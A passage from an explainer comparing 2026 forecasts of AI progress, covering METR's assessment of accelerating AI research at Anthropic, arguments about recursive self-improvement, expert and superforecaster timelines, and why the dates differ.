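An overall speed-up of 2 then means *f* is about 55%. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55% would raise the speed-up only to 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. If AI helped with 90% of the work, the speed-up would be 5.7. This is a simplified model, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. But it shows why weak judgement about goals could become the main obstacle, and how much would change if AI's judgement improved.

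In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, is less than a year away if the trend simply continues. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months but wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

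Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He found METR's report strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second. Better models do more research, which produces better models, but this loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 6%, and that to 3.6%, the gains fade out after adding up to 25%, whereas if it leads to 12%, and that to 14.4%, they keep growing. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop.

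Naam draws a much more cautious conclusion from data OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that the gap between forecasts and messy real work is widening. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. His finding and METR's can both be true, since an AI agent may manage only short tasks reliably in everyday research while its developer's models improve twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

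### Forecasts of different events

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which reports two surveys from August. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about the future. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they work for a company whose success depends on such predictions, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join it.

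Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* seems far more conservative at first. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by 2025 performance.
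- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2047.

Without the condition, the date would be later. If one person held the median expert's views, the overall chance by 2050 would be 80% × 50% = 40%. It would reach 50% around 2057, assuming the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

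The panel may also have been too cautious about the near term. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was that AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The panel also answered before AI proved the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and before METR's report on Anthropic. Those developments might have led the experts to bring some forecasts forward, though none shows that AI can do every office job.

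Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), focus mainly on AI's effects on society. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people's habits and organisations will determine how quickly those effects occur. They see a "growing chasm" between results on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

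| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja | When a released model will score above 95% on the scale based on a well-educated adult | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Anthropic's staff | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When AI will beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
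| METR | How fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate |

A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and still give bad advice about benefits. It would fulfil the prediction by Anthropic's staff but not meet the institute's milestone, which covers all desk work, including benefits advice. The dates 2030 and 2050 could therefore both be right, although the people who gave them probably disagree about the speed of progress.

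METR estimated how fast AI is improving, but not how far it is from superintelligence. If the abilities that developers can check automatically would take another eight years to develop at the old rate, doubling the rate would cut that to four. But if judgement about goals and people also took eight years and didn't speed up, a system with both would still be eight years away.

None of these groups gave a date for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The institute's milestone comes closest because it requires breadth, but a system could reach it by being slightly better than a very good benefits adviser, while Bostrom's definition requires an intellect that is much better.
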